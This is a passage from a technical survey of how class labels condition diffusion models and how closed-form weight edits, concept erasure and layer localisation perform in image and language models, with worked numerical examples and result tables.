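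Rombach and colleagues trained six latent diffusion models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The models are named LDM-1 to LDM-32, after the factor by which the autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture. All six take in the class label through cross-attention, using a lookup table with one learned vector of 512 numbers per class instead of a text encoder.

With one token, the softmax divides a number by itself:

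$$a_{i1} = \frac{e^{s_{i1}}}{e^{s_{i1}}} = 1$$

Every image position therefore receives the same vector, $W_O W_V c$. If "ball" were the only token in the toy example, its weight would rise from 0.67 to 1 where the ball is forming and from 0.21 to 1 in the background, so the layer would add (0, 1, −1) at both positions.

The label's attention map is uniform in every layer, so a DAAM heat map for "malamute" wouldn't show where the dog is. The queries and keys don't affect the output or the training error, so training can't make them useful. The label's vector also doesn't depend on the denoising step, so each layer adds one fixed vector for malamutes in every picture and at every step.

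Adding the same vector everywhere can still have different effects in different places, because the image vectors already differ and later layers are non-linear. For example, a later convolution might respond to the malamute vector only where an outline has begun to form. This arrangement works well enough in practice that LDM-4 reached an FID of 10.56 on ImageNet, or 3.60 with classifier-free guidance.

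### Adaptive layer normalisation

A label can also enter without any attention. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) put class information into the normalisation layers of a U-Net, which earlier image generators had also done. Most class-conditional transformers now use adaptive layer normalisation. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, give a formula for it. For entry $k$ of the vector $h$ at one image position, it amounts to

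$$h'_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, and $h'$ is the resulting vector. The condition $c$ is the sum of a vector for the label and a vector for the timestep (the noise level). A small learned layer in each block turns $c$ into the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$.

Every position gets the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the scale $\gamma$ can move positions in opposite directions. Suppose two positions have the vectors (1, 3) and (5, 1), which normalise to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If a label doubles the first entry's scale, that entry falls from −1 to −2 at the first position and rises from 1 to 2 at the second. The shift $\beta$ moves both positions the same way, as does the vector from one-token cross-attention. Adaptive normalisation can therefore amplify differences already in the image,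 but it can't create differences between identical vectors.

A later version, adaLN-Zero, adds a gate $\alpha$, also computed from $c$, that scales what each attention or feed-forward layer $F$ contributes:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,F(h')_k$$

All the gates start at zero, so each block passes its input on unchanged when training begins. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as important for stable training.

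### Comparing the designs

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), Peebles and Xie introduced the diffusion transformer and tested four ways of supplying the class label and the timestep. They trained the same 28-block model with each design for 400,000 steps on ImageNet. In the "in-context" design, the label and the timestep join the image sequence as two extra tokens, much as text does in joint attention. The FID scores below were measured without guidance.

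| Design | FID | Billions of operations per run | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context tokens | 35.24 | 119.4 | 449 |
| Cross-attention | 26.14 | 137.6 | 598 |
| Adaptive layer normalisation | 25.21 | 118.6 | 600 |
| adaLN-Zero | 19.47 | 118.6 | 675 |

adaLN-Zero clearly won and became the standard. But ordinary adaptive normalisation was only slightly better than cross-attention, so most of the advantage came with the gates and their zero start. Peebles and Xie didn't give cross-attention a zero start, as the designers of PixArt-α later did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that normalisation is a much better route for a label than attention, though it is cheaper to run.

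AdaLN-Zero also has more parameters than the in-context version. Each block computes six sets of 1,152 numbers from the condition: a scale, a shift and a gate for self-attention, and the same three for the feed-forward layer. The layers that compute them contain about 223 million weights, a third of the model, and account for nearly all the difference.

The cross-attention version also differs slightly from the one-token case, because it attends to two tokens, one for the timestep and one for the label. An image position that attends more to the timestep attends less to the label, so the label's attention map could vary across the image.

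Each design also carries the timestep, so some of the differences may not come from the label. *One-Step Diffusion Distillation via Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) tested the label alone, in a transformer that generates a picture in one step. Adding the label's vector gave an FID of 12.43, while adaLN-Zero gave 17.19, worse than the 15.20 of a model with no label. This was a small model for a different task, but the result is a reason not to treat the ranking as a general rule.

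### What the condition vector contains

In six class-conditional transformers, Pham and colleagues found that the vectors $c$ for different classes pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99. Much of this similarity probably comes from the timestep. For example, the label vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding the same timestep vector (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995. In U-Nets, they found such high similarity only when they included the timestep.

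In a model called REPA, they also set some of the vector's 1,152 entries to zero at every step. The Inception score in the table is higher when an image classifier recognises the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes.

| Entries set to zero | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176 |
| 448 smallest | 7.21 | 172 |
| 762 smallest | 9.22 | 125 |
| 1,110 smallest | 56.2 | 20 |
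| 2 largest | 7.85 | 164 |
| 8 largest | 523.8 | 2 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that a few large entries carry the label's meaning and that two thirds of the vector is redundant. The first 448 entries seem dispensable, but removing 762 cut the Inception score by more than a quarter, and the 42 largest entries alone were far from sufficient.

Removing the eight largest entries destroyed the pictures, more damage than one would expect from losing the class alone. Those entries may contain much of the timestep, which the network needs to remove the right amount of noise. Setting entries of the label's vector to zero before adding the timestep would separate the two effects.

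Text-to-image transformers also use adaptive normalisation. In these models, a few channels (entries of the image vectors) have extremely large values at every position. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traced these values to peaks in the gate $\alpha$. In Stable Diffusion 3, their size changed with the timestep but hardly varied across 1,000 prompts. Setting them to zero in one layer preserved the objects and layout but damaged fine detail.

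Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, conclude instead that such channels carry semantic information that depends on the prompt. Image quality collapsed when they set these channels to zero, but zeroing the same number of weak channels had little effect. The collapse alone doesn't show whether the images lost meaning or detail. Still, a channel with a value near 150 for every prompt could vary by one or two units between prompts, which might be enough to matter.

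### One dog or many small ones

The clearest evidence on how a class label produces an object in one place comes from *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used the largest class-conditional model from Peebles and Xie, which divides a picture into 16×16 patches. Each patch could attend only to patches within a short distance, but adaptive normalisation still gave every patch the full label.

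With the label "golden retriever" and a distance of three patches, the model produced a patchwork of small dogs that merged into one another. Each dog was about as large as the attention window. With normal attention it produced one dog. The label is therefore enough to make each neighbourhood look like part of a golden retriever, but the model needs long-range self-attention to coordinate the neighbourhoods into a single animal. (The limit isn't strict, since information can still travel further by passing through several blocks. The model also never trained with it, which may explain some of the damage.)

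Zhang, Hu and colleagues then varied when the label or the long-range attention was available. On their time scale, 1 is pure noise and 0 is the finished picture.

- Supplying the label only between 0.7 and 0.2 still gave a recognisable golden retriever. Withholding it during that period and supplying it at all other times gave a much worse one.
- When they supplied the label for only a tenth of the run, an image classifier made the fewest errors if that tenth ran from about 0.5 to 0.4.
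- Long-range attention was also most useful around 0.4, even when the model had no label for the rest of the run.

So the label matters most around when distant patches need to agree. However, it changed the network's estimate most later in the run, at around 0.2. The researchers suggest that the model does unnecessary work at that point. Another possible explanation is that a small change made earlier has more steps in which to grow.

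These experiments change all 28 blocks together, so they show when the label has its effect but not in which blocks. Experiments on the label in single blocks are scarce, and apparently no published test gives one block of a trained diffusion transformer a different label from the rest. The tracing experiment on the 3D model WaLa comes close. Restoring adaptive normalisation in one block at a time never repaired the broken sphere, but the condition there was a set of points, which also entered through cross-attention.

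Some indirect evidence comes from training. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) withheld the label from the first four or eight blocks of some models, and the results improved. It added a classification loss at the same time, which may explain the improvement, but these models evidently did not need the label in their early blocks.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Researchers were locating objects inside image generators before cross-attention became common. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a vector of random numbers into a picture in one pass. A GAN is trained to produce pictures that a second network misclassifies as real. Each GAN in the study produced one kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms, and received no label or prompt. The method for locating objects needs only a way to recognise them in the output.

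1. The program generates pictures, and a segmentation model outlines the objects in each one.
2. For every unit (one channel of a convolutional layer), the program compares the area where the unit is most active with the outlines. A unit that is active mainly on trees is a candidate tree unit.
3. To test for causation, the researchers switch a set of units off by setting it to zero, or on by setting it to a high value, and measure how much of the object disappears or appears.

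If $s$ measures how much of the object the picture contains at the chosen positions, the causal effect of a set of units is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with the units switched on and off. Because objects usually depended on several units, the program searched for a set with a large joint effect.

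Switching off tree units removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings intact. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports that the GAN filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN treats chairs as an essential part of a conference room. It may treat windows the same way in bedrooms, where they were harder to remove.

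The main test for doors was switching units on. The same 20 units produced a door on a building, in a suitable size and style, but almost never in the sky or on a tree, apparently because later layers suppressed the door where it didn't fit. Units can therefore control an object without being able to produce it everywhere, much as a cross-attention layer may fail to restore a style by itself.

In a GAN with 14 convolutional layers, units that matched objects were common in the middle layers, 4 to 7. The first layer had almost none, and units in layers from 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The GAN took no text input, so a similar division between layers in a text-to-image model needn't come from how it processes the prompt.

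### Methods that still work

Much of the toolkit for text-to-image models can be adapted to class labels.

| Method | One label token in cross-attention | Adaptive layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the condition's attention map | Uninformative, because the map is uniform | Impossible, because there is no map |
| Measuring the attention contribution | Possible, and constant for each layer and label | No direct equivalent |
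| Swapping the condition in chosen layers | Possible | Possible if the timestep stays the same |
| Restoring activations, probing, steering or removing units | Possible | Possible |

For one-token cross-attention, the contribution is the length of $W_O W_V c$, which one can calculate without generating an image. Subtracting the average of this vector over all classes before taking the length would remove the part that the layer adds regardless of label.

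Adaptive normalisation is harder to decompose because the label multiplies the image's activations as well as adding to them. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) warns that, in FLUX, the dependence of this modulation on the prompt and timestep could interfere with interpretability methods designed for ordinary transformers. One alternative is to run a block twice with the same image vectors and timestep but different labels, and measure the difference between its outputs at each position. Unlike a uniform attention map, this would show where in the image the block's response depends on the label. Swapping the label in that block during generation would then test whether this response affects the final image.

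## Changing the weights at the located layers

Swapping a prompt or steering a layer affects only the pictures generated while it is applied. Permanently stopping a model from imitating an artist, or making it draw the current British monarch by default, requires changing the weights. Fine-tuning can do this but takes many training steps. A closed-form edit calculates the new weights directly from a formula, which takes about a second.

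### Keys, values and a least-squares formula

Cross-attention multiplies each token's vector $c$ by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Both steps are linear, and their input comes only from the text encoder, so an editor can choose the key and value a word should produce without generating an image. Queries can't be chosen this way because they depend on the partly finished image.

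*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) presents TIME, a method that uses this property. To make a model draw blue roses by default, TIME encodes the source prompt "a pack of roses" and the destination prompt "a pack of blue roses", then pairs each source token with the same token in the destination. It drops "blue", which has no match, but the destination vector for "roses" already contains information about blue. TIME then edits the matrices so that the source vector for "roses" should produce the key and value that the destination vector produced before the edit.

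Let $W$ be an old key or value matrix, $c_i$ the source vectors and $c_i^*$ their destination partners. The target outputs are $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

where the second term penalises moving away from the old weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda(W'-W) = 0$$

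and collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives the solution:

$$W' = \left(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the inverse exists and the solution is unique.

The simplest case has one number in place of each matrix and vector. Let the old weight be 3, the original input 2, the target input 1 and the penalty 0.01. The target output is 3 × 1 = 3, and the new weight is

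$$w' = \frac{0.01 \times 3 + 3 \times 2}{0.01 + 2^2} = \frac{6.03}{4.01} \approx 1.504$$

The output for the original input falls from 6 to about 3.01, almost exactly as intended. But the new weight applies to every other input too, so an input of 5, which might stand for an unrelated word, now gives 7.52 instead of 15. Researchers call this side effect interference.

Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, so an edit can leave some inputs alone. If it changes the target for a single vector $c$, the output for any other vector $x$ changes by

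$$(v^* - Wc)\,\frac{c\cdot x}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}$$

The edit doesn't change the output for a word whose vector is perpendicular to $c$, but it changes the output for a word with a similar vector nearly as much as for the edited word. A stronger penalty shrinks the intended change and the side effects by the same factor. With $\lambda = 4$ in the one-number case, the new weight is 2.25, and both outputs fall by a quarter instead of a half.

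Four methods use versions of this formula. Orgad and colleagues' TIME came first, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) extended it. Basu and colleagues developed DiffQuickFix after their causal tracing experiments and LocoEdit after their prompt-swapping experiments.

| Method | Weights it changes | How it limits side effects |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | Key and value matrices in all cross-attention layers | Penalty for moving away from the old weights |
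| Unified Concept Editing | The same matrices | List of concepts to protect |
| LocoEdit | Key and value matrices in a few located layers | Penalty |
| DiffQuickFix | Output projection of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Penalty |

### How far an edit spreads

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, TIME changes 2.2% of the denoising network's weights in about 0.4 seconds. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 104 pairs of prompts, each with a source, such as "a dog", and a destination, such as "a green dog". They left out pairs where the unedited model often failed to generate the destination when prompted for it directly. After each edit, they generated pictures from the source prompt, from related prompts that should also change ("a puppy"), and from neighbouring prompts that should stay the same ("a cat"). They then used CLIP to determine which description each picture matched.

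| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompt shows the change | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts show the change | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring prompts don't show it | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edit usually worked, but it also affected many neighbours. General quality measures did not reflect this. On ordinary COCO captions, the FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88. Good average scores on unrelated prompts therefore don't show that an edit is precise.

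Keys and values both contribute to an edit's spread to other prompts. On a small validation set, editing only the value matrices changed 59.8% of pictures from related prompts and left 69.4% of those from neighbouring prompts unchanged. Editing the keys as well changed 67.8% of the pictures from related prompts and left 65.4% of those from neighbouring prompts unchanged.

Interference gets worse as edits accumulate. When Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once, 89% of the pictures from the source prompts still showed the change, but only 47% of those from neighbouring prompts stayed as they should. They also used TIME to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of 35 professions. Their bias score, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone has the same gender, fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when they edited one profession at a time, but only to 0.48 when they edited all 35 together.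 Professions with the same stereotype affected one another most. For example, an edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female CEOs.

### Protecting chosen concepts

Unified Concept Editing limits the damage by naming the concepts that should stay the same. With $E$ for the vectors to edit and $P$ for the vectors to protect, it minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

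The solution has the same form as before:

$$W' = \left(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{P} Wc_jc_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

TIME's penalty is the special case that protects every coordinate axis equally, rather than particular concepts. Gandikota and colleagues also add the axes to the list of what they protect, so that the inverse exists.

A two-number version of the earlier example shows the effect of protecting an input. The old weights are (3, 1), the original input is (2, 0), and its target output is again 3. The last column shows the result of protecting the input (1, 1) instead of using a penalty.

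| Input | Old output | Edit with penalty 0.01 | Edit that protects (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the edited concept | 6 | 3.01 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.50 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |

The protected input keeps its old output, but the output for (0, 1), which the ordinary edit preserved, now changes. Protecting a list of concepts can therefore move interference to concepts that are not on the list.

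To erase an artist, the method changes the weights so that the artist's name produces the same keys and values as a general word such as "art". Gandikota and colleagues took a set of 1,000 artists, erased different numbers of them from Stable Diffusion, up to all 1,000, and protected the rest each time. The table shows the effect on images generated from COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists protected | CLIP score | FID |
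|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model was nearly intact after 100 erasures and badly damaged after 500. The protected list shrinks as the number of erasures grows, so the table doesn't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of protecting fewer. However, protecting 500 artists was enough to keep interference low with only ten erasures, so the number of erasures seems to matter independently.

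Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate pictures well. A simpler explanation may be that the edits disturb too much of the space of text vectors. Each edited vector can change a matrix's output along one more direction in that space, which has 768 dimensions in early versions of Stable Diffusion, so 500 edits can affect most of it. Applying the same edit to 500 names whose styles the model can't imitate would help distinguish these explanations.

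Objects were easier to remove. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with no protected concepts. On average, an image classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 2.6% for the erased object and rose from 78.2% to 79.8% for the other nine. Nguyen and colleagues had much less success erasing the same kinds of object by deleting individual cross-attention weights, so giving one word a new output is evidently more precise.

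Protecting concepts also helped reduce gender bias in pictures of professions. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, TIME reduced the average bias from 0.67 to 0.44, and adding protected concepts to TIME reduced it to 0.31. Their full method reached 0.22 by checking each profession's pictures after every edit and protecting a profession once it was balanced.

The choice of replacement also affects how much erasing a concept damages others. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that erasure affects only nearby concepts, and that using the same generic replacement every time causes avoidable damage. Both findings fit the formula for the change in another word's output, which depends on how similar that word's vector is to the erased word's, and on the distance between the erased word's old output and its target. A closer target means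 a smaller change, but one that is too close may leave the erased concept recognisable.

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists RECE as a further refinement of the cross-attention update and MACE as a hybrid that uses a closed-form solution to combine many small LoRA edits.

### Editing fewer layers

Changing fewer layers can also limit side effects. LocoEdit uses the formula only in the layers that prompt swapping identified, such as two of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It maps the last token of the subject, for instance the end of "Van Gogh", to the corresponding token of a neutral prompt.

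DiffQuickFix changes a single matrix in the text encoder, the output projection $W_O$ at the layer that causal tracing had identified, which is also linear. The new matrix should map the last subject token's vector after the attention step to the output that the old matrix gave for a replacement such as "painting". Every cross-attention layer receives the finished text embedding, so this one change affects all of them.

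Both methods achieved their main aims. After a DiffQuickFix edit to update the US president, the CLIP score with the old president's name fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average score with the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. LocoEdit weakened styles most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. It updated facts better than DiffQuickFix. It was slightly less effective than other methods on objects, because it tended to change some of an object's features instead of replacing the whole object.

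Basu and colleagues measured side effects with 320 generic prompts that placed everyday objects on a beach, in a forest, in a city or in a house. The table gives the CLIP scores for these prompts.

| | After removing a style | After changing an object |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |

LocoEdit did less damage, particularly when it removed a style. But most of these prompts are far from the edited concepts, so they resemble the COCO captions that missed much of TIME's interference. In a closer test of DiffQuickFix, Basu and colleagues removed one of ten styles and objects and generated the other nine. The scores hardly changed, even for Monet after the removal of Van Gogh. Ten concepts are a small sample, though, and a CLIP score can miss subtle changes of style. (Basu and colleagues also compared LocoEdit with an edit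 to every cross-attention layer, but only in example pictures.)

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, where the edited model produced incoherent images. Basu and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder. Unlike CLIP, T5 may put much of a name's meaning in tokens before the last, and editing only the last token leaves those earlier tokens unchanged.

This explains why a style might survive the edit, but not why the pictures became incoherent. Perhaps the last token's vector in T5 also resembles those of many other words, so changing its output would disturb theirs too. Kaplan and colleagues' token-by-token tests on FLUX, which also uses T5, suggest that it might work better to first find the tokens that carry the name's meaning and edit those instead.

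### Fine-tuning selected blocks

Localisation can also guide ordinary training. For two tasks, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-α only in the blocks where a concept's words made the largest attention contributions.

The first was personalisation, which teaches a model to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs. No existing word refers to this particular dog, so the researchers located the blocks for "dog" in general. They then trained nine of the 28 blocks to associate the dog with a new identifier. The resulting pictures followed prompts, such as a request for the dog in origami style, better than those produced by training the whole model. This method also did less damage to the model's ability to draw other breeds, such as huskies.

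In the unlearning experiment, five blocks were trained to forget an artist's style, and this was repeated for the 30 artists the model imitated best. The training images were generated from neutral prompts such as "a painting of a harbour" but paired with prompts that named the artist. After 200 training steps, the style was about as weak as after full fine-tuning, with less damage to other styles and general image quality. Training was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

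These savings are modest for training less than a fifth of the blocks, because all 28 blocks still run at each training step and gradients must pass back through every block after the first trained one. The comparison with full fine-tuning also does not separate the benefit of choosing the right blocks from the benefit of training fewer of them.

### Blocking a concept or deleting it

Editing a key or value matrix changes the signal a word sends into the image, but not the convolutional, self-attention and feed-forward layers that turn that signal into brushstrokes. In the one-number case, the edited weight turns the original input of 2 into 3.01, but an input of 3.99 produces the old output of 6. If later layers produce Van Gogh's style whenever they receive a 6, any prompt that produces a 6 will still bring the style back.

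Two of Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. TIME worked best when the unedited model could already draw the destination (correlation 0.73), as expected if the edit only redirects a word. The old options also remained available, since after edits that made a profession more male, prompts that explicitly asked for a woman in that profession still produced one 99.7% of the time.

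Unified Concept Editing reduced detected nudity on the I2P prompts by only 49% when it gave the word "nudity" the keys and values of an empty prompt, although the same method removed most objects almost completely. The explanation may be similar. Prompts can produce nude images without using the word, and an edit aimed at one word may not affect those prompts.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that redirect the prompt's guidance from methods that make the model less likely to produce the concept at all. Suppressing the concept resists attacks better but can damage similar concepts more. Closed-form edits to keys and values appear to redirect guidance. A lower CLIP score doesn't distinguish redirection from suppression. Later tests could still recover supposedly erased concepts.

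Redirection is enough, or even preferable, for some purposes. For example, a model that draws the new monarch by default should still draw the old one when prompted by name. The difference between redirecting a concept and removing it matters more when the aim is to make certain pictures impossible, especially if users can download the weights and search for other inputs that produce those pictures.

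Zarei and colleagues also fine-tune the self-attention and feed-forward layers in the selected blocks, which could remove part of what produces a style. But the training examples all pair prompts naming the artist with neutral paintings, and the network can fit those examples just by changing how it handles the name.

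## Whether localisation predicts where edits succeed

LocoEdit weakens an artist's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by changing two of the 16 cross-attention layers. This shows that the edit works at those two layers, but the other 14 might have worked just as well. To find out whether localisation helps, one also has to edit the layers it did not select.

### Ranking the layers twice

A full test scores every layer with the localisation method, edits each layer separately with the same editing method, and compares the ranking by localisation score with the ranking by edit success. Suppose a model has five layers with these results.

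| Layer | Localisation score | Localisation rank | Edits that succeed | Editing rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 70% | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 95% | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 90% | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 30% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between a layer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of layers, then

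$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences here are −2, 1, 1, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$.

That is a fairly good correlation, and localisation did separate the three useful layers from the two poor ones. But editing only the top-located layer would succeed 70% of the time instead of 95%. The top-located layer can also be the best one to edit even when the correlation is 0, as it would be if the editing ranks were 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

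A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the success rates differ. Success rates of 97%, 99%, 98%, 95% and 96% would give the same correlation of 0.6, but the choice of layer would hardly matter, so it also helps to know how much lower the success rate is at the layer picked by localisation than at the best layer.

### Facts in language models

Doubts about localisation began with language models. Causal tracing had linked facts to early and middle feed-forward layers, which guided the design of ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one such layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested for individual facts whether causal tracing predicts where edits succeed.

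They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ is the probability afterwards, the edit scores

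$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13. Facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. The correlation was close to zero at most layers. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

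These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failure, and the other layers varied too little for tracing to explain much. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, another model and other editing methods. Across a wider set of editing tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Of the remaining 41.5%, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points.

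They suggest this is because a language model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on how a fact is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in language models. It traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used. An edit should hold for all phrasings, so these traces don't identify one layer to change.

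*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for models that take both speech and text. Edits were better and more specific at layers and words with larger tracing effects. For speech, tracing at the first and last words of the subject identified the same layers, 27 to 29 of the audio encoder. Edits based on the first word, which had the larger effect, worked better. This supports using tracing to choose the word, as in GPT-J, but not the layers, which were the same in both cases. For text, edits based on the last word worked better, but the layers also differed.

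### Random heads that work as well as selected ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where the evidence for localisation seemed strong at first but later disappeared. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a linear probe on each head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. During generation, they added a vector to each selected head, based on the difference between that head's average activations for truthful and untruthful answers.

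The answers became more truthful. Wang and Veitch also did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, a control that many localisation studies lack. The results were much worse, and often there was no noticeable effect.

They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small change to the weights, rather than calculating a vector from averages. The change was limited to the chosen heads and trained to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as training the whole model in the same way. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, including those where the simpler vectors had failed. Of 24 heads chosen at random and trained one at a time, five matched the whole-model result, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

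The earlier difference likely arose because the probe and the vector came from the same activations. If a head's activations separate the two kinds of answer poorly, its probe is inaccurate and its vector is noisy. The noisy vector then makes the edit fail, even if the head would be a good place to intervene.

The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign probabilities to given answers. The experiment also covers only one model and one very general behaviour. A more specific concept, such as the lettering on a sign, may be controllable from fewer places. Still, a successful edit at a located component doesn't by itself show that the location is special. Better results there than at random components show this only if the edit is equally well made in both places.

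### Two diffusion models for text

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of rankings. Masked diffusion language models generate text by starting with a row of masked tokens and filling them in step by step, somewhat as image models remove noise.

For two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo moved an editing window of four feed-forward layers through the network, one layer at a time, and measured how often the model gave the new answer. They edited with MEMIT, a method related to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They averaged the tracing scores over the same windows. The rank correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream.

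In Dream, the tracing scores fell after the early and middle layers, while edits worked over a much wider range. Better tracing would probably not help, because other localisation methods gave almost the same ranking. One multiplied activations by gradients and another switched off feed-forward layers, and each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. Localisation methods can therefore agree closely and still predict the ranking of edits poorly.

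Using localisation to choose which layers to edit would still do little harm in Dream. Editing also worked best in the early and middle layers, so the located layers were good places to edit, though many others were too. In terms of the five-layer example, the correlation is low, but editing the located layers loses little edit success.

The 0.98 for LLaDA doesn't contradict the results for GPT-J, because the two studies compare different things. Park and Jo compared layers, using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues mainly compared facts, asking whether a fact with a strong trace at some layer is easier to edit there. If the early and middle layers are the best place to edit every fact, including facts that trace elsewhere, the averages will match and the individual facts won't. (Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so both curves are smooth, and a high correlation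 is less impressive than it would be for separate layers.)

Three further models gave similar results overall, except that tracing did not predict the better place to edit in DiffuGPT-m, a small model with 355 million parameters. The tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

A good location doesn't guarantee a good edit either, so a failed edit doesn't necessarily mean the location was wrong. In LLaDA, 92% of edits succeeded when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four tokens long. MEMIT calculated the edit with the answer fully masked, but during generation the model also processes partly filled answers. Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the calculation and edited the same layers, which raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%. Their calculation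 also used more optimisation steps, but extra steps alone raised the rate to only 39%.

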